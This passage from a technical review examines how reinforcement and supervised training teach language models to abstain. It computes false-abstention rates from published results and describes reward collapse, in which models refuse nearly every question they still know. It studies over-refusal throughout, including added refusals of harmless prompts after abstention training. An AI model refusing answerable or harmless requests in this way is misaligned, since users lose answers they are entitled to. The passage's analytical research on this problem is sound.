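The test mixes questions that have a reliable answer with questions that do not, so "answerable" here describes the question and not the model's knowledge. The paper reports recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains), precision and overall accuracy. Together they imply that about 45% of the questions are unanswerable. If u is that share, the false-abstention rate follows:

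false-abstention rate = recall × u × (1 / precision − 1) / (1 − u)

The table shows the more effective of the two selections for each model. The false-abstention rates are approximate because the published figures imply slightly different values of u from row to row.

| Model | Recall, original data | Recall, rewritten data | False abstention, original data | False abstention, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
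| OLMo 2 1B | 35 | 49 | about 14 | about 25 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48 | 63 | about 13 | about 27 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42 | 63 | about 13 | about 30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47 | 63 | about 11 | about 25 |

By this calculation, false abstention roughly doubled in all four models, an increase that Luo and colleagues describe as "a minor over-refusal penalty". Overall accuracy barely changed, because the extra abstentions on answerable questions cancelled out the gains on unanswerable ones. Rewriting 1,600 random examples had a weaker effect. False-abstention rates were about 15% to 19%, and recall rose less or not at all.

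### Combining abstention training with safety training

Chat models also learn to refuse harmful requests, and that training may interact with abstention training. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, trained three models with CRaFT and with a safety dataset that teaches them to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. They tried CRaFT first, the safety dataset first, and a single run on the mixed data. The figures are again for correct and wrong answers.

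| Model and test | Original | CRaFT only | CRaFT, then safety | Safety, then CRaFT | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 63.1 / 19.8 | 51.6 / 8.7 | 57.5 / 12.0 | 42.2 / 8.3 | 37.9 / 14.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 26.5 / 42.1 | 18.3 / 21.0 | 24.0 / 34.7 | 9.0 / 9.5 | 10.1 / 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 45.3 / 30.3 | 43.8 / 11.0 | 44.8 / 11.6 | 41.1 / 15.3 | 40.3 / 18.6 |
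| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 13.1 / 52.1 | 15.6 / 30.3 | 16.3 / 29.3 | 12.5 / 13.6 | 14.3 / 20.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 68.2 / 19.6 | 53.3 / 9.2 | 67.5 / 8.8 | 43.6 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions | 26.3 / 33.9 | 20.3 / 24.4 | 25.4 / 15.2 | 12.8 / 12.4 | 19.5 / 23.8 |

On TriviaQA, CRaFT lowered the share of questions answered correctly by 15 points for Gemma and 11.5 for Llama, but only 1.4 for Qwen. It also made Llama and Qwen refuse more harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. Llama's refusal rate on these prompts rose from 26% to 60% and Qwen's from 35% to 55%, although Gemma's fell. Training on trivia questions can therefore make a model refuse requests that have nothing to do with missing knowledge.

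Safety training after CRaFT restored most of the lost correct answers. Gemma recovered 14 points on TriviaQA without giving more wrong answers, so the gain did not come just from guessing more often. Llama gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. When safety training came before CRaFT, all three models answered fewer questions correctly than after CRaFT alone.

Son and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why the two kinds of training interact. They compared the models' internal states for prompts that call for a refusal with those for closely matched prompts that do not. The difference between these states had a similar direction whether the reason to refuse was missing knowledge or safety, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. Training that strengthens or weakens one kind of refusal is therefore likely to affect the other.

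This does not explain why the order matters so much. In all three models, safety training alone lowered correct answers on TriviaQA more than CRaFT did, yet the same training raised them when it came second. The researchers used these test results to choose the best order, so the recovery may be smaller on new questions.

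## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

The supervised and DPO methods need labels that specify in advance which questions the model should refuse. Reinforcement learning can do without them, because a grader scores the model's own responses during training. If "I don't know" has its own score, the scores determine when abstaining is worthwhile. Cheng and colleagues' PPO version fell between the two approaches, because its reward model was trained on their ten-in-ten labels.

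### The break-even point

The usual scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and some value r for abstaining. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Abstaining earns r for certain. It therefore pays to abstain when 2p − 1 is less than r, which means:

p < (1 + r) / 2

The break-even point is 50% when r = 0 and 75% when r = 0.5. When r = −0.9, it is 5%, so the model should attempt almost every question.

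If a model is right 60% of the time on a group of questions, answering them earns 0.2 on average. The model should therefore answer them all when abstaining earns 0 or −0.9, and refuse them all when abstaining earns 0.5. In the second case, a test that checks one answer from the base model will count about 60% of the refusals as false abstentions, even though refusing earned more than answering would have on average. With r = 0, the same refusals would also reduce the model's average reward. A false-abstention rate is therefore of little use for assessing a model's judgement unless the break-even point is known.

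Some papers write the scheme differently. If abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ, the break-even point is λ / (1 + λ), so λ = 1 is equivalent to r = 0 and λ = 3 to r = 0.5. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the break-even point is the reward for abstaining.

GRPO, the most common algorithm in this work, compares each response with the average of its group. Suppose r = 0 and the model's eight responses to a question include four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is 0.25, so an abstention scores below average and becomes less likely. With one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is −0.5, so abstaining becomes more likely. GRPO thus trains the model to answer when more than half of its attempted answers are right and to abstain when fewer than half are, without labels for which questions it should abstain on.

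### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with r = 0 and a language model as the grader. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. They trained and tested the models with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

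Wei and colleagues' supervised baseline follows R-Tuning's replacement method, with "I don't know" as the target only for questions where all 256 sampled responses are wrong. They also tested the PPO method from *Rejection Improves Reliability* and a version of their own training that scores abstentions the same as wrong answers. The table gives correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions as percentages of all questions, averaged over the four test sets. They published DPO results only for Llama with documents.

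| Version | Llama, no documents | Qwen, no documents | Llama, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
| Supervised, no abstention targets | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0 | 21.3 / 78.7 / 0 | 41.1 / 58.9 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 |
| PPO with knowledge labels | 24.9 / 34.7 / 40.4 | 16.5 / 39.1 / 44.4 | 37.0 / 35.4 / 27.6 |
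| DPO | – | – | 41.0 / 51.1 / 7.9 |
| Repeated DPO, best round | – | – | 44.3 / 31.7 / 24.0 |
| GRPO, abstentions scored as wrong | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

Without documents, TruthRL and R-Tuning made Llama abstain about equally often, but its share of correct answers was 11 points higher with TruthRL. Better abstention may not explain all of that difference, since ordinary supervised training also lowered Llama's share of correct answers, by 7 points, while GRPO without a reward for abstaining raised it by almost 5.

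Plain DPO did not reduce Llama's correct answers, but it barely taught the model to abstain. Repeating DPO on new responses from the latest model worked better for three rounds, after which the results got worse. At its best, this method produced correct answers as often as TruthRL, but its rate of wrong answers was 13 percentage points higher.

The small drop from 32.1% to 31.0% for Llama understates how many correct answers TruthRL loses. The version that scores abstentions as wrong is a better baseline, because its training differed only in the reward. Compared with that version, TruthRL gave 16% fewer correct answers for Llama without documents, 35% fewer for Qwen and 15% fewer for Llama with documents. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the baseline attempted nearly every question.

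These totals aren't enough to calculate TruthRL's false-abstention rate on factual questions. For Llama on CRAG with documents, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 49%. Wei and colleagues conclude that their model abstains only when it lacks knowledge. They cite its 84.5% abstention rate on a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, where some baselines gave wrong answers to nearly every question. This is good evidence of justified abstention, but questions that no method can answer can't be used to detect false abstentions.

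The TruthRL results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, are more informative. The untrained model solved 83.0% of the problems, and the TruthRL model abstained on only 2.7%, so its false-abstention rate can't exceed about 3%. R-Tuning made the model abstain on 91.3%. Even if it abstained on every problem the untrained model failed, it must also have refused at least about 90% of those the untrained model solved. The supervised model in *Rejection Improves Reliability* also abstained too often on these problems.

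Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even point | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 prevented about seven wrong answers for each correct answer lost. Raising it further to 0.5 eliminated more correct answers than wrong ones.

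The grader mattered far more than the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with a rule-based check, the trained model abstained on 96.4% of CRAG questions and answered none correctly. A strict grader that rejects valid answers lowers the model's apparent chance of being right, so abstaining earns more reward than answering, even on questions the model knows.

### Larger penalties for wrong answers

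Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty λ for a wrong answer. To check whether stating the penalty was enough without training, they first told 11 leading models of the time what it was and invited them to abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, even at a penalty of 100, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

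The researchers then trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5 4B for each penalty on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition math problems. The last column compares each model with the one trained at λ = 0, which almost never abstains. We can use the totals to bound the false-abstention rate within a fairly narrow range.

| Penalty λ | Break-even point | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | False-abstention rate |
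|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 | 0% to 7% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 26% to 39% |

At λ = 1, training nearly halved the number of wrong answers but lowered accuracy by one point. At λ = 10, the model refused at least a quarter of the problems that a model trained without the penalty had solved. A high refusal rate is expected under this reward, since a model should refuse even a problem it gets right 85% of the time. The totals don't show how many of the refused problems were of that kind.

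In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. At λ = 1, the model solved 77.5% of the puzzles and abstained on 19.5%. When the researchers gave it the same puzzle again after each abstention, up to 64 times, it solved 92.5% and abstained on 0.5%. About four fifths of the answers it gave after first abstaining were correct, well above the break-even point of 50%.

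By that measure, the model had at first refused about 16% of the puzzles it could eventually solve. But each attempt is a new chain of reasoning, and some get stuck while others reach a solution. Abstaining can therefore be sensible on a stuck attempt even if the model could solve the puzzle on another. This hardly happens with trivia, where the model either recalls a fact or doesn't.

The answer rate was also unstable at high penalties. With λ = 10, the model refused 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but this fell to 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, it came to refuse everything and continued to do so for the rest of training.

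Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train one model on MATH to adjust its caution to a penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained models.

### Fixed rewards and UCPO

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *UCPO* that any fixed reward for abstaining will be wrong for some combination of model and task. Their scheme gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so if abstaining earns 0.5, a model scores higher on average by abstaining whenever its chance of answering correctly is below 50%.

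On tasks where the model is usually right, abstentions score below the group's average and disappear. On hard tasks, most attempts fail, so abstentions score above the average and become more common, which leaves fewer attempts from which the model could learn to solve the problem. Zeng and colleagues show that when right answers are very rare, the total push towards abstaining grows until half the responses are abstentions, and it stays positive after that.

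UCPO replaces the fixed reward in two steps. It first compares right and wrong answers only with each other, so the number of abstentions doesn't affect how strongly training favors a right answer. It then gives each abstention the advantage of a right answer multiplied by a factor γ, which depends on the shares of right (R), wrong (W) and abstaining (U) responses in the group:

γ = (1 − U) × W / (U + W) − U × R / (R + W)

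The factor γ is positive when few responses abstain and negative when many do, so the abstention rate should settle in between. If 60% of the model's attempts at a question are right, γ reaches zero when 39% of the responses are abstentions. If 90% are right, it reaches zero at 22%. Taken one question at a time, the formula therefore discourages the model from always or never abstaining, but it also encourages some false abstention, even on questions the model nearly always gets right.

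The paper reports accuracy on attempted questions and an F1 score, the harmonic mean of that accuracy and accuracy on all questions. These two figures determine the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The table gives these shares, rounded, for Llama 3.1 8B on 500 MATH problems and for both of the paper's models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

| Version | Llama, MATH | Llama, MMLU-Redux | Qwen3 8B, MMLU-Redux |
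|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46 / 54 / 0 | 65 / 35 / 0 | 87 / 13 / 0 |
| GRPO, no reward for abstaining | 44 / 56 / 0 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 87 / 12 / 1 |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 28 / 41 / 31 | 72 / 28 / 0 | 87 / 12 / 1 |
| Fixed reward of 0.5 | 16 / 12 / 72 | 65 / 18 / 17 | 85 / 11 / 5 |
| Fixed reward of 0.8 | 7 / 5 / 87 | 64 / 19 / 17 | 87 / 11 / 2 |
| UCPO | 45 / 29 / 26 | 60 / 14 / 26 | 80 / 7 / 13 |

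With a fixed reward of 0.8 for abstaining, Llama must have refused at least 72% of the MATH problems it had solved before training. The same reward hardly changed Qwen's behavior on MMLU-Redux. On MATH, UCPO kept almost all of Llama's correct answers and removed nearly half of the wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, however, it led to fewer correct answers than any of the fixed rewards. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 also did worse with UCPO, getting 81% correct compared with 89% with a prompt alone.

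Zeng and colleagues tested a Qwen3 8B model trained with plain GRPO on the questions that the UCPO model refused, so UCPO's false-abstention rate can be calculated with the GRPO model, rather than the base model, as the reference. On GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, UCPO abstained on 29% of the questions, and GRPO got 37% of those right. On MMLU-Redux, UCPO abstained on 13%, and GRPO got 55% of those right. Dividing by GRPO's accuracy on the whole test gives the false-abstention rate, the share of GRPO's correctly answered questions that UCPO refused, which is about 18% on GPQA and 8% on MMLU-Redux.

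More than half of the refusals on MMLU-Redux were therefore on questions that the reference model answered correctly. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a sign of real uncertainty, because GRPO's accuracy on the whole test was 88%, and a model that can rule out two of four options will be right half the time by guessing. The refusals were far better targeted than random ones would have been. But the figures don't show whether the correct answers came from lucky guesses or shaky knowledge, and in both cases a user who wants the answer doesn't get it.

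### Why the answer rate collapses

To limit such drift, reinforcement learning normally subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty measures how far the trained model's response probabilities have moved from the base model's. But Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, under certain conditions, this penalty can't pull a model that refuses everything back towards answering.

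Their argument treats the decision to answer as a gate. For each question, the model has an internal value v, and the probability s that it answers rises from 0 to 1 as v increases. Let m be the average score for answering, v₀ the base model's value and β the weight of the KL penalty. Training then pushes v by an amount proportional to:

s × (1 − s) × [m − β × (v − v₀)]

The first term in the square brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty. Both are multiplied by s × (1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, 0.01 when it answers one time in a hundred and 0.0001 when it answers one in ten thousand. A model that almost never answers therefore gets almost no evidence that its answers would be right, and the KL penalty's pull back towards the base model weakens at the same rate.

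For questions the model knows, m is positive and pushes v up, so this alone doesn't explain why the model would stop answering them. But questions share parameters. If answering everything would lose points on average over the training questions, training makes the model less likely to answer in general, including on questions it knows. Che and colleagues show that this collapse doesn't happen if each question has its own independent v.

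The KL penalty is also too small to prevent the model from learning to refuse every question. If the base model answers 88% of the time, a model that never answers has a KL divergence from it of about 2.1. With a typical β of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02 points per question, so total refusal is worthwhile whenever answering everything would lose more than that. As the model collapses into refusal, the average training reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress on a chart.

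GRPO adds a second problem because it divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose only one response in a group of eight attempts an answer and the rest abstain with a score of 0. The lone answer then has an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 10. When answers are this rare, the size of the penalty has no effect and the break-even point moves to 50%.

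Normalization helps explain why different rewards can produce similar answer rates, but it can't be the whole explanation. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Llama abstained on 17% of MMLU-Redux with a fixed reward of either 0.5 or 0.8, even though answers were common. Zhang and colleagues found that the answer rate barely changed when they retrained TruthRL with different rewards, whereas in Wei and colleagues' own test it changed by 18 points.

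### Collapse on questions the model still knows

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 1.5B with questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The model had to begin each response with either an answer token or a refusal token, so the researchers could read the probability of abstention directly. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything would lose points. They also avoided GRPO's normalization to rule it out as the cause.

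They then measured false abstention directly, on 500 separate questions that the model answered with high accuracy. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept almost all of its knowledge. All three training runs had the same result.

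A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median probability of answering the known questions stayed at 1.000, which confirms that the hard questions caused the collapse. In the collapsed model, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, as the theory predicts. The reward gradient in the control model was 108.

A single run with the 7B model also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, and by the end the median probability of answering was back at 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65. Few developers would train for thousands of steps in the hope of such a recovery.

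These experiments show that extreme false abstention can arise without any loss of knowledge. They don't show how common it is, since the researchers built the question mix to trigger it and used a fixed first token instead of ordinary sentences. The researchers suggest that TruthRL avoided the problem because its training data may not have met the condition about losing points. That is plausible for the runs with documents, but less so for Qwen without documents, since the version that attempted nearly every CRAG question got only 35% right. By the theory's main condition that model was at risk, yet it still answered a third of the questions after TruthRL training.

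### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward has one part for being right and one for honest confidence, where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term is smallest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. With that term alone, a model that gets a question right 40% of the time could score better by always answering it wrong and reporting zero confidence. Setting α above 1 removes that incentive, and the researchers set it to 2. Abstention happens only after training, when a developer picks a minimum confidence and withholds answers below it.

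With the same questions, the 1.5B model's answer rate rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model reached an answer rate of 98% and an accuracy of 94%. The confidence signal came from a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. At the start, the 1.5B model's signal would have withheld about half the answers to questions the model got right more than 90% of the time, so a poor signal can cause false abstention even when training doesn't collapse. Whether a model could learn to state such confidence in words remains untested.

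### The instruction in the prompt

The results so far apply when the prompt allows the model to abstain. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half of the training prompts. When they removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions, where abstaining is the correct response, fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before a user's questions.

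The model seems to have learned to treat the instruction as its cue to abstain, perhaps because half of its training prompts did not include the instruction. Wang and colleagues ran this test only on unanswerable questions, but a model that no longer abstains on those is unlikely to refuse many questions it could answer. Its false-abstention rate would be close to zero even if its judgement had not improved.

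A prompt that allows abstention can also make a model refuse questions it could answer, even without abstention training. Before any such training, Che and colleagues' 7B model answered 91% of the questions it could answer when the prompt gave it no option to abstain, and 51% when it did. Anyone who gave that option to the trained model but not the base model would mistake the prompt's effect for an effect of training. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama 2 Chat 7B, where an instruction alone produced a false-abstention rate of 37%.

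Prompt wording also differs between studies. Zeng and colleagues instruct the model not to guess if there is "any uncertainty", which encourages more refusals than simply allowing it to say "I don't know". Their false-abstention rates of 18% and 8% therefore reflect both the prompt and UCPO, and other studies' rates are comparable only if the base model was tested with and without the same instruction.

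Wang and colleagues' main results are totals, so the false-abstention rate can't be calculated from them. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the model has less than a 10% chance of being right. On TriviaQA, one version of Qwen3 4B went from 34% correct and almost no abstentions to 41% correct and 40% abstentions.

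## Tests where the question itself is answerable or not

In other tests, whether a question can be answered depends on its wording or on the text supplied with it. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a math problem that asks for x² + y without defining y. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a question about whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. In reading tests, the passage may not contain the answer. The model should abstain in all these cases.

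These tests count every refusal of an answerable question as false. That includes refusing a complete competition problem that the model used to get wrong, although the user has lost nothing. The base model may also refuse some answerable questions, so the effect of training is the change in the false refusal rate.

These tests also require a different skill, which is recognizing whether a problem gives enough information to be solved. A model can often do this without being able to solve the problem, so it can avoid false abstentions in these tests while knowing little about its own limits.

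### The SUM dataset and solvable math problems

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) introduces SUM, a set of unanswerable math problems made from about 40,000 competition problems. The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini model make each problem unanswerable where it could, for example by deleting a condition, making one vague or removing the question. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that 87% of the altered problems were properly unanswerable.

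They then trained each of four models twice with PPO, once on ordinary problems only and once with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable SUM problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentages without and with the SUM problems. The last column averages GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 23 and two harder tests.

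| Model | Refused unanswerable SUM problems | GSM8K correct | AMC 23 correct | Average of five solvable tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 → 73 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 | 53 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2 → 90 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 | 53 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0 → 1 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 | 49 → 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 75 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 | 34 → 32 |

The average loss in accuracy was only two to four points, and false abstention may not have caused all of it. The 1.5B model lost ten points on AMC 23 even though it hardly learned to abstain. That test has 40 problems, and the SUM runs also trained on fewer solvable problems. Shi and colleagues report accuracy but not refusals on the solvable tests, so the false-abstention rate remains unknown.

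Some models lost more accuracy on solvable tests when a larger share of their training problems was unanswerable. With half the training problems unanswerable, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. It stayed between 50% and 53% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

The SUM-trained Qwen 7B models also refused 94% and 99% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, a set of general questions. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to reason about their uncertainty. But they did not use SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions, so a model that refused every general question would have scored 100%.

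### Abstain-R1

Liang and colleagues measured refusals on answerable questions. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in two stages, starting with supervised training on 4,600 examples from 12 of the datasets in AbstentionBench. The examples cover math, medicine, reading comprehension and other fields, and about half are answerable. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the target responses, which abstain on unanswerable questions and then explain what is missing.

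The second stage used GRPO on SUM problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. On an unanswerable problem, an abstention earned 0.3, or 1 if a second model accepted the explanation of what was missing. Every response could also earn a point for correct formatting.

The break-even point under this reward depends mainly on how likely the problem is to be unanswerable. Call that chance q, and let p be the model's chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. If d is the penalty for a false abstention and k the reward for a justified one, abstaining pays when:

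q / (1 − q) > (p + d) / k

With p = 0.5 and a good explanation (k = 1), the model should abstain if it estimates that the problem is more than 60% likely to be unanswerable. If false abstentions carry no penalty, this cut-off falls to 33%, or to zero for a problem the model has no chance of solving. In that last case, the model should refuse if it estimates even a small chance that the problem is unanswerable.

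Liang and colleagues tested the models on about 1,480 answerable questions and a similar number of unanswerable ones. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| After supervised stage | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 |
| After both stages (Abstain-R1) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 |
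| Both stages, half the penalty | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| Both stages, no penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

False abstention went from 18.8% before training to 17.3% after the first stage and 20.4% after the second. These changes are small, since each rate has a margin of error of about two points. Justified abstention, however, increased greatly. Before training, the model abstained on answerable questions twice as often as on unanswerable ones.

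Removing the penalty raised false abstention to 36.2%, as the break-even calculation would suggest. Skipping the supervised stage gave a false abstention rate of 12.5%, lower than the full recipe's, with almost as many justified abstentions. But the study also aimed for correct explanations of what was missing, which that model rarely gave.

The last row suggests that training on unanswerable questions led Abstain-R1 to give 15% fewer correct answers than it might have, since the model got 67.5% right without those questions in training. Liang and colleagues conclude that their gains did not make the model worse on answerable questions, because accuracy on those rose by 8.4 points. TruthRL reduced Llama's correct answers by a similar share, compared with the same training without a reward for abstaining.

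The overall rate also hides large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Abstained on answerable, before → after | Correct on answerable, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 4.5 → 0.4 | 46.6 → 71.2 |
| Biology | 34 → 25 | 55 → 67 |
| Social bias | 34 → 21 | 64 → 78 |
| Medicine | 5 → 11 | 39 → 43 |
| Ethics | 0 → 8 | 95 → 87 |
| Reading comprehension | 23.5 → 29 | 52.5 → 54 |
| Fact-checking | 47 → 50 | 28 → 24.5 |
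| World knowledge | 21.5 → 39 | 42.5 → 37 |

Math makes up about a third of the answerable questions and was the only subject in the second stage. Outside math, false abstention rose from about 26% to 30%.

The world knowledge questions come closest to a closed-book test, and on them the two meanings of false abstention give different results. Abstentions on answerable questions rose by 17.5 points, while correct answers fell by 5.5 points and wrong answers fell by 12. Most of the extra abstentions therefore seem to have replaced wrong answers, and a closed-book study would have counted those abstentions in the model's favor.

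Some tests mix the two kinds of answerability. *Abstain-QA*, the multiple-choice set in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), makes half its questions unanswerable by replacing the correct option with a plausible wrong one, so a model has to know the answer to notice that the correct option is missing. On the part drawn from PopQA, Abstain-R1 raised abstention from 36% to 61% on unanswerable questions and from 9% to 12% on answerable ones.

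### TIAR and the conversion from precision and recall

Many studies of this kind, including the one by Luo and colleagues, report recall and precision instead of a false-abstention rate. Precision here is the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these measures on AbstentionBench to test a variation on TruthRL.

TIAR starts from TruthRL's three-way reward and adjusts how strongly training favors abstentions. If p is the share of the model's attempted answers to a question that are right, TIAR adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of every abstention. Each abstention therefore gains 0.6 when 20% of attempts are right and loses 0.6 when 80% are right. Pan and colleagues make this adjustment after GRPO has compared the responses so that it doesn't weaken the reward for rare correct answers.

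They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 656 CRAG questions. All have answers, so the models learned to abstain when they lacked knowledge, whereas AbstentionBench mostly tests whether a model notices a defect in the question. The table gives recall and precision for one dataset from each category. RFT is supervised training on the model's own correct answers.

| Category (dataset) | Model | R-Tuning | RFT | DPO | TruthRL | TIAR |
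|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown (Known Unknowns) | Llama | 95.7 / 88.0 | 100 / 95.8 | 100 / 88.5 | 100 / 92.0 | 100 / 95.8 |
| | Qwen3 | 100 / 69.7 | 95.7 / 84.6 | 100 / 71.9 | 100 / 74.2 | 100 / 65.7 |
| Underspecified intent (BBQ) | Llama | 90.6 / 75.5 | 84.8 / 87.2 | 91.2 / 78.5 | 91.5 / 78.5 | 92.4 / 77.9 |
| | Qwen3 | 85.6 / 97.6 | 84.5 / 97.2 | 84.9 / 97.5 | 84.6 / 97.9 | 85.3 / 98.1 |
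| Stale (FreshQA) | Llama | 66.1 / 74.1 | 66.7 / 78.7 | 70.1 / 74.3 | 75.7 / 73.6 | 75.1 / 73.9 |
| | Qwen3 | 84.2 / 78.4 | 67.2 / 77.3 | 81.4 / 77.8 | 82.5 / 79.8 | 81.4 / 79.6 |
| Underspecified context (UMWP) | Llama | 60.7 / 99.1 | 61.7 / 99.2 | 61.1 / 98.7 | 65.5 / 99.2 | 63.8 / 99.1 |
| | Qwen3 | 97.8 / 87.6 | 92.9 / 90.9 | 97.6 / 87.9 | 97.5 / 88.8 | 97.6 / 90.7 |
| False premise (QAQA) | Llama | 45.6 / 72.6 | 45.6 / 76.5 | 47.0 / 75.7 | 46.7 / 76.4 | 46.7 / 77.3 |
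| | Qwen3 | 90.2 / 71.8 | 70.5 / 70.0 | 88.8 / 69.5 | 87.7 / 72.0 | 89.5 / 71.8 |
| Subjective (KUQ Controversial) | Llama | 67.7 / 84.1 | 70.9 / 86.0 | 68.2 / 82.1 | 66.5 / 85.5 | 69.7 / 83.9 |
| | Qwen3 | 91.7 / 82.8 | 68.2 / 77.2 | 93.2 / 81.8 | 91.7 / 82.2 | 90.8 / 83.8 |

The category names are Pan and colleagues' own. Kirichenko and colleagues put BBQ, which tests for stereotyped assumptions, under underspecified context.

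TIAR has no consistent advantage here. Pan and colleagues write that it has the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in five of six categories. The count reaches five only if it includes every category where TIAR leads or ties for the lead on at least one of the two models. The table also omits the untrained models, so readers can't tell how much any method changed the scores.

The formula applied earlier to Luo and colleagues' results converts these figures into a false-abstention rate, with u as the share of unanswerable questions in the test:

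false-abstention rate = recall × (1 / precision − 1) × u / (1 − u)

If u is the share of questions that are unanswerable, recall × u gives the justified abstentions as a share of all questions. Multiplying that by (1 / precision − 1) gives the false abstentions as a share of all questions, and dividing the result by (1 − u) gives them as a share of the answerable questions.

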